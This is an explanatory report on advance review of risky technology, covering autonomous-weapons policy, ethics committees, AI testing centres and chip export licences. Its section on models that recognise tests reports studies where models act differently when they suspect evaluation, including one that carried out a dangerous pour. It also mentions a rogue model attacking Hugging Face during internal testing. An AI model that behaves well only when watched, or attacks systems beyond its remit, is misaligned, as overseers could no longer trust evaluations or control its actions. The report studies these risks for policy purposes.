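Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Government lawyers ask whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether soldiers can aim it at military targets and limit its effects.

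Suppose an army wants a drone that circles over an area and attacks anything it identifies as a tank. In tests, it mistakes one bus in 200 for a tank. At that rate, it has about a 1% chance of attacking a bus in a stretch of desert with two buses, and would be expected to attack about two buses in a town with 400. Lawyers might approve the drone for the desert but not for the town, so they have to state in the approval where the army may use it.

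Article 36 doesn't specify how a state should carry out the review, or require an outside reviewer or published results. More than 170 states have joined the protocol, but only a small minority are known to review weapons regularly. A state could approve the drone without testing it on buses, and other countries would probably never find out.

The United States hasn't joined Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions but requires legal reviews of new weapons under its own policy. For autonomous weapons, it adds a second review by senior officials.

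### The Pentagon's senior review

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. The department first issued the policy in 2012 and revised it in January 2023.

A drone needs the senior review if it selects its own targets, as when an operator tells it to attack any tank of a certain model. If the operator picks out a particular formation of tanks and the drone only guides itself to them, it is semi-autonomous and doesn't need the review.

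Three officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins: the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They check that the design allows commanders to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The weapon must also be designed to finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or to stop or ask for instructions if it can't. The officials need to see a preliminary legal review and plans for testing.

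Officials review the weapon again before it enters service, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research. By then the department should have tested the drone in realistic conditions, including against an enemy who tries to fool it. The officials also check that operators have been trained, that engineers can reprogram the drone quickly if it misbehaves, and that a final legal review is complete. If they refuse, the military is not allowed to field the weapon.

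The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that human judgement means broader involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and doesn't require a person to approve every shot. A commander who sends a drone over the desert for an hour could meet that standard without seeing any of the tanks it attacks.

The directive deals with new software more explicitly than most civil rules do. After the initial operational tests, engineers must test any further change to check that it hasn't weakened critical safety features. If the drone's algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets differ substantially from what the officials approved, it needs both senior reviews again. Teaching it to attack lorries or moving it from the desert to a town would presumably count, but a small improvement in its navigation would need only the tests. The distinction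 is sensible, but somebody has to decide what "substantially" means, and a series of small updates could add up to a very different weapon.

Several kinds of autonomous weapon don't need the senior review. The main exemption covers supervised systems that defend bases and crewed ships by shooting down incoming missiles or drones, where waiting for a person to choose each target could be fatal. The directive doesn't cover cyberspace capabilities, so if the military turned the flaw-finder into a program that chose and attacked computer networks by itself, it wouldn't require senior review, although other approvals might be needed.

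The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". Everyone who conducts or supports the review works for the federal government, mostly for the department that wants the weapon, whereas Boeing had to persuade a separate agency that its aircraft was safe.

Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) calls the policy an inadequate response to the ethical and legal problems of autonomous weapons, and notes that it keeps the basic structure of the previous version.

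### How often does the review happen?

In March 2019, more than six years after the policy began, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had been required to go through the senior review. Officials disclosed less after the 2023 revision. In August of that year, one told a reporter that the process had started, but the department wouldn't say which weapons it had reviewed or whether it had approved any, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

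Breaking Defense took the 2019 statement to mean that either no proposed weapon had met the conditions for review or officials had waived the review for any that did. The first explanation could be good news, because the policy may have led engineers to avoid review by leaving the choice of targets to a person. But the military may also not have been ready to build weapons that would need review.

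Congress should know more than the public does about the autonomous weapons the department has approved and deployed, because the law requires the department to report on them to Congress every year until the end of 2029. The department must also tell Congress about waivers and changes to the directive. These duties do not let Congress refuse a weapon, but they make it harder for officials to use the waiver routinely without anyone outside the department noticing.

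### Faster reviews in 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year afterwards. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* describes this as the first fixed schedule for revising the policy. The deadline passed on 3 September, and the department had apparently not published a new version by early December.

The order is part of a broader effort to adopt military AI faster. A week later, US Senator Gallego (2026) warned Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in a letter that a rushed revision could endanger American troops and allies. He asked how the department would limit the risk if it shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement.

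An annual revision could improve the policy. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* argues that the definitions of autonomy need updating, and CSIS wants the definition to cover all the software used from finding a target to attacking it. Under the present wording, a weapon would count as semi-autonomous even if software found, identified and recommended the target and the person who formally selected it had only a few seconds to disagree. Updating the definition would bring more weapons under review, but shortening the tests would make the review less useful.

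The Pentagon has already speeded up the approval of weapons against drones. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a memo of 28 September that calls for legal reviews within 10 days of receiving the necessary information. The armed services may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates a new risk. (Hegseth issued a corrected copy of the guidance in November.)

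The memo also tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon. That is reasonable when enemy drones are attacking a base, because people could die during a slow review. But an official who refuses a request must sign an explanation, which makes it slightly easier to approve it. The directive already exempts many supervised defensive weapons from the senior review, so the legal and safety reviews are the main checks left.

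The reviewers may soon have much more work. The Pentagon wants a new Autonomous Warfare Command to begin operating by 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that targeting doctrine revised in April describes future AI that "initiates actions with human monitoring", though a Pentagon official said the department's AI doesn't currently select or strike targets autonomously.

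Because the directive is the department's own policy, the department can weaken it without asking Congress. The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (Coons and Reed, 2026) would make the review and verification of autonomous weapons a legal requirement. A Senate committee included rules on these weapons in its draft of the annual defence bill, but the Arms Control Association considered their passage uncertain in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

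### Licences for the people who design robots

These reviews all examine machines, but in February 2017 the European Parliament suggested also setting standards for the people who design and use robots. It voted 396 to 123 for a resolution asking the European Commission to propose laws on robotics. Attached to the resolution was a draft charter with a code of conduct for engineers, a code for research ethics committees, and "licences" for designers and users.

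Under the designers' licence, an engineer would have needed approval from an independent committee drawn from several disciplines before testing a robot in a real environment or involving people in its development. This would have closed one of the gaps in American ethics review, because a team might have needed approval to test a delivery robot on a pavement even if the passers-by weren't research subjects. Designers were also supposed to make the robot's decisions traceable and include a way to switch it off. The users' licence would have barred people from turning a robot into a weapon.

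The charter's licences were mostly lists of good conduct written as permissions and prohibitions. They weren't licences in the legal sense, because the charter didn't create an authority to grant them, an exam for designers to pass, or a penalty for working without one.

Parliament couldn't turn the resolution into law by itself, and the Commission never proposed the two licences or a general system of robotics ethics committees. Public debate was mostly about a different part of the resolution, which suggested that the most advanced robots might one day have legal status as "electronic persons". More than 150 experts signed an open letter against that idea in 2018.

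Some of the charter's less controversial ideas reappeared in later product laws. The AI Act requires record-keeping for high-risk systems. Developers must also get approval before testing some of those systems in real conditions, but they apply to a market regulator instead of an ethics committee, and 30 days without a reply usually counts as approval. This rule is probably easier to enforce than a designer's licence would have been, but a market regulator is less likely than an ethics committee to ask whether the robot should be built at all.

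### Axon's armed drone

Axon, the American company that makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras, set up an ethics board in 2018 with outside experts on AI, policing and civil liberties. In 2019 the board advised against putting facial recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed not to do so.

The board later spent about a year discussing a small trial in which police would use a drone armed with a Taser. In May 2022 it voted 8 to 4 against the trial. Later that month, a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced that the company would develop Taser drones that could be installed in schools to stop mass shootings.

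This went far beyond the plan the board had rejected. The board had considered a limited number of drones used by trained police, not permanent installations in schools with cameras that could watch children all day. The board objected publicly the same day. Smith wanted to prevent massacres, and a drone that stunned a gunman within seconds could save lives. But the board doubted that it would work in practice, and feared that police would use armed drones more and more widely, especially against people they already treated badly.

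On 5 June Axon said it was pausing the project. Nine of the board's twelve members resigned anyway, saying they had lost faith in the company as a responsible partner. The board's vote in May hadn't stopped Smith, but the public dispute probably contributed to the pause. Board members could speak out partly because they had jobs elsewhere, whereas an employee on an internal committee might not risk doing so.

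Axon then created a new advisory council on ethics and equity. In 2023 it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian company that makes small indoor drones for police. In December 2025 police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras with facial recognition, the feature that the first board had advised against six years earlier.

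## Under what conditions does advance review work?

A review can be good in most respects and still fail because of one weakness. Axon's first ethics board could criticise the company freely but couldn't stop the armed drone. The Federal Aviation Administration could have refused to certify the Boeing 737 MAX, but its training officials didn't know how strong the MCAS software had become.

Seven conditions account for most of the failures and successes in other fields:

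1. The reviewer learns of the activity before it can do harm.
2. The reviewer can judge the evidence.
3. The reviewer is independent of the applicant, and of anyone else who wants a particular answer.
4. The reviewer can stop the work.
5. The reviewer must give reasons and hear appeals.
6. The decision comes fast enough to be worth waiting for.
7. There are few ways around the rule.

Some of these conditions conflict. Appeals take time, for example, and the people best able to judge a frontier model have often worked for a company that makes one.

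### How many mistakes to expect

Even a reviewer that meets all seven conditions will make mistakes. Suppose an authority receives 100 applications to release AI models, and 5 of the models are dangerous. Its test catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. On average, the authority will hold 4 dangerous models and 9.5 safe ones, and will let 1 dangerous model through. About 70% of the models it holds will therefore be safe, even though the test is fairly accurate.

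The authority can change the score at which a model fails, or it can look for a better test. (All these figures are invented.)

| Test | Dangerous models held | Safe models held | Dangerous models let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: catches 80%, wrongly flags 10% | 4 | 9.5 | 1 |
| Looser threshold: catches 60%, wrongly flags 3% | 3 | 2.85 | 2 |
| Stricter threshold: catches 95%, wrongly flags 30% | 4.75 | 28.5 | 0.25 |
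| Better test: catches 90%, wrongly flags 5% | 4.5 | 4.75 | 0.5 |

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other. The stricter threshold stops an extra 0.75 dangerous models and holds up an extra 19 safe ones, or about 25 safe models for each dangerous one. That is worthwhile if a dangerous model could help start a pandemic, but not if it would only make scam emails slightly better. A better test reduces both errors, so an authority may gain more from improving its tests than from arguing about where to set the threshold.

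The value of advance review also depends heavily on how rare dangerous models are. If only 1 application in 100 is dangerous, the original test holds back, on average, 0.8 dangerous models and 9.9 safe ones per 100 applications, so more than 90% of its alarms are false. Officials who see mostly false alarms may stop taking them seriously.

A second examination of the held models would help. If it is as accurate as the first and makes its mistakes independently, it will clear all but about 1 of the 9.5 safe models held in the original example. But it will also clear an average of 0.8 of the 4 dangerous ones, raising the number of dangerous models that get through from 1 to 1.8.

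### The same project before different committees

Nobody can calculate such error rates for real ethics committees, because nobody knows which projects were dangerous. Researchers have instead sent one project to many committees and compared the answers.

*Research ethics committee decision-making in relation to an efficient neonatal trial* (Gale, Hyde and Modi, 2016) reports an experiment in which 12 British committees reviewed an identical trial plan without their members knowing about the experiment. The trial would compare two common ways of feeding premature babies during blood transfusions, and would enrol every eligible baby unless the parents opted out. Nine committees approved it, and three rejected it because they considered opt-out consent invalid.

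If applicants chose committees at random and could try a second one after a refusal, only about 1 in 22 would be refused twice. Applicants who can choose between committees can therefore easily get around those that disagree. But the three refusals had the same cause, and Gale and colleagues concluded that the committees needed guidance on opt-out consent. Clear guidance might have removed most of the disagreement. AI committees would face many more questions on which no guidance has been written.

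Other English committees disagreed more. Trace and Kolstoe (2017), in *Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review*, analysed 15 committees' reviews of a trial of Chinese herbal medicine. Nine committees asked for changes and six gave an unfavourable opinion. Together they raised 130 different points, but only eight of these appeared in more than half of the reviews. Of 20 committees that considered a study of sleeping boxes for babies, 15 asked for changes and five gave an unfavourable opinion.

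Agreement doesn't prove that a committee is right. In an undercover test, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) invented a medical device that matched official examples of high-risk products and asked three real American review boards to approve a human trial. According to GAO's *Human Subjects Research* (2009), two refused on safety grounds. The third thought the device was "probably very safe" and didn't check a false claim that the government had already cleared it. This is one of the few cases in which the correct answer was known, but three boards are too few to estimate an error rate, and the investigators were looking for weaknesses.

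The United States has about 2,300 institutional review boards, but federal agencies have not established how well these boards protect research participants. GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023) attributes this partly to a lack of validated measures. Two agencies inspect boards to check whether they follow the regulations. One aims for only three or four routine inspections a year, and at that rate it would need more than 400 years to visit every organisation that runs a board. The other averaged 133 inspections a year.

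The agencies have since met to discuss how to measure effectiveness but had not adopted a new method by December 2025. GAO's suggestions included giving boards mock applications. An AI authority could test its examiners this way from the beginning, for example by sending them a model with a deliberately hidden dangerous ability and counting how many find it.

### Learning of the work in time

Belfield observes that, until recently, governments learned about a new frontier model only when its developer announced it or chose to tell them. The US government now has testing agreements with several developers. Edwards (2026) reports in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* that these agreements let government evaluators examine models before release, often with the safeguards reduced or removed. This access is useful because an evaluator who sees only the public version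 may be measuring the safeguards instead of the model's abilities.

The agreements are voluntary, though, and access shortly before release can still be too late. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that, during internal testing, a rogue model had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. An examiner waiting for a release application would have had nothing to examine yet. Advance review would have required the developer to give notice of the test itself.

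### Who can judge the evidence?

The American testing centre, part of the Commerce Department, has the access but very little money. The administration recently renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what Britain's AI Security Institute receives. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* adds half of a two-year loan to reach $15 million. By that count, the British institute has almost six times as much funding, and it also has more than three times the staff.

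Funding matters because AI companies can pay good testers far more than the government does. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress in July 2026 that this made recruitment hard, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Representative Jay Obernolte thought CAISI would eventually need about $100 million a year, but his bill would provide $20 million.

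The centre had nevertheless completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, and Transformer describes its technical talent as among the strongest in Washington. But in their safety documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, OpenAI and Anthropic credited the British institute with finding several vulnerabilities and the American centre with none. The centre may have found some that the documents left out, since part of its work is classified. It has also stopped publishing its own reports, so outsiders can't check.

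Private companies can supply some of the missing tests. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), Scale AI published DualChem in October 2026 as a standard test to help agencies judge the risk of AI models in chemistry. Scale also sells data to AI developers, so the government has a reason to check the test before relying on it.

Tests designed for chatbots can also miss what AI agents do. Sayash Kapoor, who with Arvind Narayanan argued against licensing in 2023, gives the example of an agent that books a flight. Older methods check only whether the booking is correct. To find out whether the agent made a serious mistake along the way, someone has to read every step it took. An agent that works for hours may take thousands of steps, so this kind of testing needs either far more staff or software that can read the steps for them.

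### Models that recognise a test

A more awkward problem is that a model may be able to detect when someone is testing it. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), whose contributors include British government researchers, explains that this can bias a test in either direction. A model might behave well because it predicts that testers are watching, or badly because it has inferred that nothing in a simulation has real consequences.

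Experiments have found different sizes for this effect. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a testing organisation, in which researchers altered a model's written reasoning. The model acted covertly more often when they suppressed thoughts about being tested, and less often when they added such thoughts. This is good evidence that awareness of testing can cause better behaviour, at least in that model. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments on open-weight models in which similar changes had at most small effects. Other research it cites suggests that models may become safer through what they learned about tests in training, without ever writing that they suspect a test.

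*SayDo* (2026) tested models that control robots. In dangerous tasks where the models' reasoning was visible, it seemed to show suspicion of a test in 19% of single exchanges and 6% of longer episodes in which the models controlled the robot continuously. For DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which accounted for most of these cases, 24% of the episodes with such suspicion were unsafe, compared with 39% of the others. The suspicion may not have caused this difference, because tasks that look like tests may also look more obviously dangerous. In one episode, a model's reasoning included the possibility that refusing was the correct behaviour in this simulated test, but the model still carried out a dangerous pour.

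Suppose the dangerous models in the earlier example recognise half of the authority's tests and behave perfectly in those. The catch rate would fall from 80% to 40%, and three dangerous models would get through instead of one. A stricter threshold wouldn't help much, because a model that recognises a test can pass at any threshold. The authority would do better to build tests from real users' requests, or to keep monitoring models after release. It could also rely more on conditions that don't depend on the model's behaviour, such as how well the company protects the weights.

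### Who influences the reviewer?

Regulatory capture is the process by which special interests influence what the government does, with or without bribery. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that it is more likely where technology changes quickly, companies know much more than officials, and a few companies hold most of the resources. Frontier AI meets all three conditions. Officials who recognise their own ignorance, including about frontier AI, ask for expert advice, and the experts often work for the companies.

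For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how companies gain influence over policy. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies shape which problems officials work on. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy, and 10 mentioned influence over academic research. The interviews identify the channels that worry experts but can't measure how often companies succeed.

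Ball argues that the risk of regulatory capture is a reason not to have a central AI regulator at all. He notes that the pressure wouldn't come only from AI companies, since lawyers, doctors, teachers and others whose incomes AI threatens could press the regulator to keep useful systems off the market. This is a serious objection to giving one agency broad power to approve AI. It has less force against an agency that may consider only a few catastrophic risks, such as biological weapons, because a lawyers' association would struggle to show that a contract-writing program poses one of them.

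Leaving safety rules to the companies also creates a conflict of interest. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* says each of the three leading developers has weakened or worked around its own safety commitments in the past two years. ARI therefore wants the government to set the standards, with advice from the companies, and to protect enforcement from "political whims".

The American testing centre has already come under political pressure. In April 2026 the White House removed the centre's new head, Collin Burns, after four days, partly because it was hostile to his former employer, Anthropic, according to Transformer. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials could alter or suppress findings. Supporters reply that being closer to the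 president could bring the centre more attention and money, which it needs.

The centre's work may not have mattered much in June 2026, when Howard Lutnick restricted Anthropic's two models. The centre seems to have tested the restricted technology days before the shutdown, but Transformer attributes the decision to a struggle between presidential advisers and business leaders. Nobody in the government or the companies was legally required to listen to the centre. A law could require officials to obtain the centre's assessment before they stop a model, and to explain any decision that departs from it.

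### The record of chip export licences

Licences for exporting AI chips show what can happen when a reviewer isn't independent. In April 2025 the Trump administration required Nvidia to get a licence before selling its H20 chip to China. Officials said the restriction wasn't up for discussion in trade talks, but three months later they promised to approve the sales, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the restriction "a negotiating chip" (Hawkins, 2025, *Nvidia, AMD to restart AI chip sales to China*).

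Trading away a restriction meant to prevent a military danger in exchange for rare-earth minerals makes sense only if the minerals are worth more than the added danger. A president can reasonably make that choice. But whether the chip is dangerous is a separate question, and licensing officials can't answer it honestly if the outcome depends on the trade talks.

Licences also didn't come quickly after the promise. In August 2025, officials described the worst backlog in more than 30 years, with key posts empty after experienced staff had left, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia H20 GPUs reportedly caught up in U.S. Commerce Department's worst export*. In 2023, the export bureau took an average of 38 days to answer an application.

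In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the administration agreed to allow sales of a more powerful chip, the H200, to approved Chinese buyers. A similar chip from AMD qualified too. In return, the government would take 25% of the revenue, which gave it a financial reason to approve sales. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's hourly fees, by contrast, gave that agency a reason to work slowly.

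A House committee published the licensing records in November 2026. The table combines figures from Eastland and Ford's *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* and Reuters' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*.

| Buyer | Chips requested | Chips approved by May 2026 | On the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | About 950,000 | 75,000 | Briefly in February 2026, then from June |
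| Tencent | 150,000 | 150,000 | Since January 2025 |
| Baidu | 43,000 | 43,000 | Briefly in February 2026, then from June |
| BYD | 4,000 | 4,000 | Briefly in February 2026, then from June |
| All Chinese buyers | 3.4 million | About 879,000 | |

The officials approved only about a quarter of the chips requested, so the licence requirement did limit how many chips companies could get. It is less clear why Tencent, which the Pentagon had already listed, received everything it requested while Alibaba received 8% of what it requested. There may be a good explanation, such as different uses or different chips, but the bureau doesn't publish its reasons. The public has these figures only because the committee's chairman used a legal power to release them.

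None of the approved chips had shipped by May. Nvidia then earned $2.4 billion from H200 sales to China in the three months to October, before it stopped shipping them. A quarter of that revenue would be $600 million.

Enforcement raised similar doubts. Commerce agents spent months investigating whether Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore, had smuggled chips. After Nvidia's lawyers contacted the agents, the case went to the Justice Department, according to a New York Times report cited by Lau and colleagues. The Commerce Department says it followed proper procedure. The department restricted exports to Megaspeed only in November 2026, after the case became a public scandal.

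A licence for AI models would be open to the same pressures if the same department granted it. This is an argument for a separate agency, published decisions and a rule against trading safety conditions for other favours, and for not creating the licence until those protections exist.

### Hearing the other side

Committees often change their minds when applicants can reply. Most of the committees in the premature babies study first objected to a sentence about the benefits of taking part, which some found coercive, but nearly all of those committees accepted a revised version. Only one of the 12 rejected the trial without corresponding with the researchers. In the two exercises that Trace and Kolstoe analysed, the committees couldn't question the researchers, and 11 of 35 gave an unfavourable opinion. The projects weren't the same, so the lack of discussion may not explain the difference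 in outcomes.

Written reasons also help others find mistakes. When committees reviewed the herbal medicine trial, their minutes didn't make clear why some refused it while others with similar concerns asked for changes, so a refused applicant wouldn't have known what to fix. A developer that loses a few weeks' sales without being told why is in the same position, and later developers can't learn from the case.

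### How fast is fast enough?

*How do 66 European institutional review boards approve one protocol* (Timmers, van Dijck and colleagues, 2020) followed one brain injury study through ethics review at 66 centres in 18 countries. The median wait for approval was 114 days, but waits ranged from one day to 535. No committee rejected the study, so most of that variation probably came from differences in procedure.

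Repeated reviews caused some of the delay. The median time to approval was 98 days in countries where one national approval covered every centre, and 189 days where each centre also repeated the full review. Purely local review was quickest, at 50 days. *Systems approach to assessing and improving local human research Institutional Review Board* describes an American institution where one committee took longer than the others because it repeated a scientific review that the Food and Drug Administration had already done. Training and data on each committee's performance removed the difference.

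Some delay happens before a committee sees an application. *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval* (Patel, Stevens and Puga, 2013) tracked one study at 14 American sites, where the boards took an average of 14 days to approve it. The researchers had taken 45 days to submit it, perhaps because the rules were unclear, and a legal deadline for the boards would not have shortened that time.

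For AI, the useful length of a review depends partly on how soon somebody publishes a similar model. In 2024 Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the test. In 2025 it used a combined index and put the average lag at about three months. The two measures differ, so comparing them may overstate how much the lag shrank. The lag could also be longer for a specialised ability such as hacking.

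Suppose a developer finishes the flaw-finder's successor and an open model will match it 90 days later. If the authority withholds the successor from everyone for 60 days, defenders have only 30 days to repair their software before attackers get the same ability. If it lets vetted defenders use the model during the review, they have all 90 days. A longer review therefore need not reduce defenders' head start, as long as the authority can tell defenders from attackers.

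### Ways around the rule

People can get around a strict reviewer by creating a lenient one. In its 2009 investigation, GAO set up a fake review board with no medical expertise and advertised it. A real medical research company asked the board to approve a trial involving invasive surgery. Because the research was private and involved no federally regulated drug or device, the board could have let the trial begin without registering with anyone. The FRONTIER Act would make this harder by licensing verification organisations, but developers could still look for the most lenient licensed organisation.

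Chinese developers also got around the export rules by renting computing power from data centres abroad that had the restricted chips, which they couldn't easily buy themselves. The Commerce Department issued an interim rule against this on 16 November 2026, years after it began restricting the chips.

A developer could also move abroad, though how much that helps depends on what the rule covers. The EU's AI Act still applies to a company that moves abroad but serves European customers. In 2023 Sam Altman said OpenAI might stop operating in Europe if it couldn't comply with the Act, but he withdrew the threat within days. A rule about training is easier to escape, because the company can train the model elsewhere and sell it over the internet.

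Moving a frontier training run to another country is still difficult. Belfield estimates that the largest run of 2030 could need tens of millions of chips and 5 gigawatts of power, about as much as a city of a million people uses. Few countries could supply that at short notice, and the building would be visible in satellite images. But this only makes rules on the largest models harder to evade, since a small team with a copy of published weights can move with a laptop.

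### Certifying countries

If developers might move abroad to avoid review, countries could agree to apply similar rules. In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) propose an international organisation that would certify countries instead of companies. Each government would regulate its own developers, and the organisation would check whether its laws and enforcement met a common standard. Members would refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries AI chips.

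Aviation already has a similar system. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well countries supervise their airlines, and other countries may restrict the flights of a country that does this badly. Certifying countries also lets companies keep their secrets from foreign inspectors. But while a customs officer can recognise an aircraft, nobody can easily tell whether a foreign company used an uncertified model to design a shoe, so the trade ban would be much harder to enforce than the chip ban.

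Belfield relies mainly on restricting access to chips. He proposes an international agency to monitor national rules, and an agreement barring countries without a certified system from importing the most advanced chips. This could work while a few companies control chip production. He accepts that building such institutions may take decades, and that his case weakens if developers learn to spread training across many small sites or need much less computing.

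Decisions like the one on the H20 would also weaken certification, because a government will accept inspections to get chips only if it believes that it can't get them otherwise. If the United States sells chips to an uncertified country in exchange for minerals, other countries will expect similar deals. China is also developing its own chips, and Huang has argued that American restrictions helped Huawei become Nvidia's top Chinese rival. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but a domestic supplier would weaken the threat to withhold chips. Certification would probably have to start among countries that already want similar rules, and it would do little about those that don't.

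### Scoring the systems

The scores below are rough judgements. A 2 means that a system largely meets the condition, a 1 that it partly meets it, and a 0 that it mostly fails it. Adding up a row would be misleading, because independence helps little if the reviewer learns of a danger too late.

| System | In time | Can judge | Independent | Can stop it | Reasons and appeals | Fast enough | Few ways around |
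|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US reactors | 2: before construction | 2: engineers can estimate hazards | 1: president set deadlines | 2: no licence, no operation | 2: public hearings | 1: Vogtle waited four years | 2: reactors are hard to hide |
| US medicines | 2: before human trials | 2: controlled trials | 1: relies on company fees | 2: no approval, no sale | 2: companies can challenge refusals | 1: some good drugs arrive late | 1: early trials can move abroad |
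| US aircraft | 1: missed the MCAS change | 2: concrete requirements | 1: makers' staff do many checks | 2: can ground a fleet | 2: makers can challenge refusals | 1: can delay new types for years | 2: aircraft need airports |
| 2026 gain-of-function policy | 1: researcher must flag the project | 1: experts, but vague definitions | 1: funding agency decides | 1: controls only funding | Unclear: guidance pending | 1: 90-day target, slow start | 0: private research mostly exempt |
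| Stanford's ethics review | 2: before the grant arrives | 1: spots risks but can't test them | 1: colleagues review colleagues | 1: can only advise against a grant | 2: panel discusses its concerns | 2: most proposals passed first time | 0: covers only some grants |
| California driverless cars | 1: permits first, but incidents can emerge late | 1: test mileage too short for rare crashes | 2: separate state agency | 2: suspended Cruise | 2: written order and right to a hearing | 1: 22 days after the Cruise crash | 2: cars are visible on public roads |
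| EU rules for frontier models | 1: early notice, but no approval before release | 1: can test, but methods are immature | 2: Commission doesn't build the models | 1: can't recall copied weights | 2: companies can go to court | 2: no wait before release | 1: people can download models from abroad |
| US chip export licences | 2: before shipment | 1: experts, but staff shortages | 0: trade talks and a share of revenue | 2: no licence, no lawful export | 0: reasons stay secret | 0: record backlog in 2025 | 0: rental abroad and alleged smuggling |
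| June 2026 letter to Anthropic | 0: three days after release | 1: testers had access, but evidence stayed secret | 0: political advisers competed over it | 2: access ended within hours | 0: no hearing or published reasons | 1: fast to stop, 18 days to restore | 0: other models could do the same tasks, by Anthropic's account |
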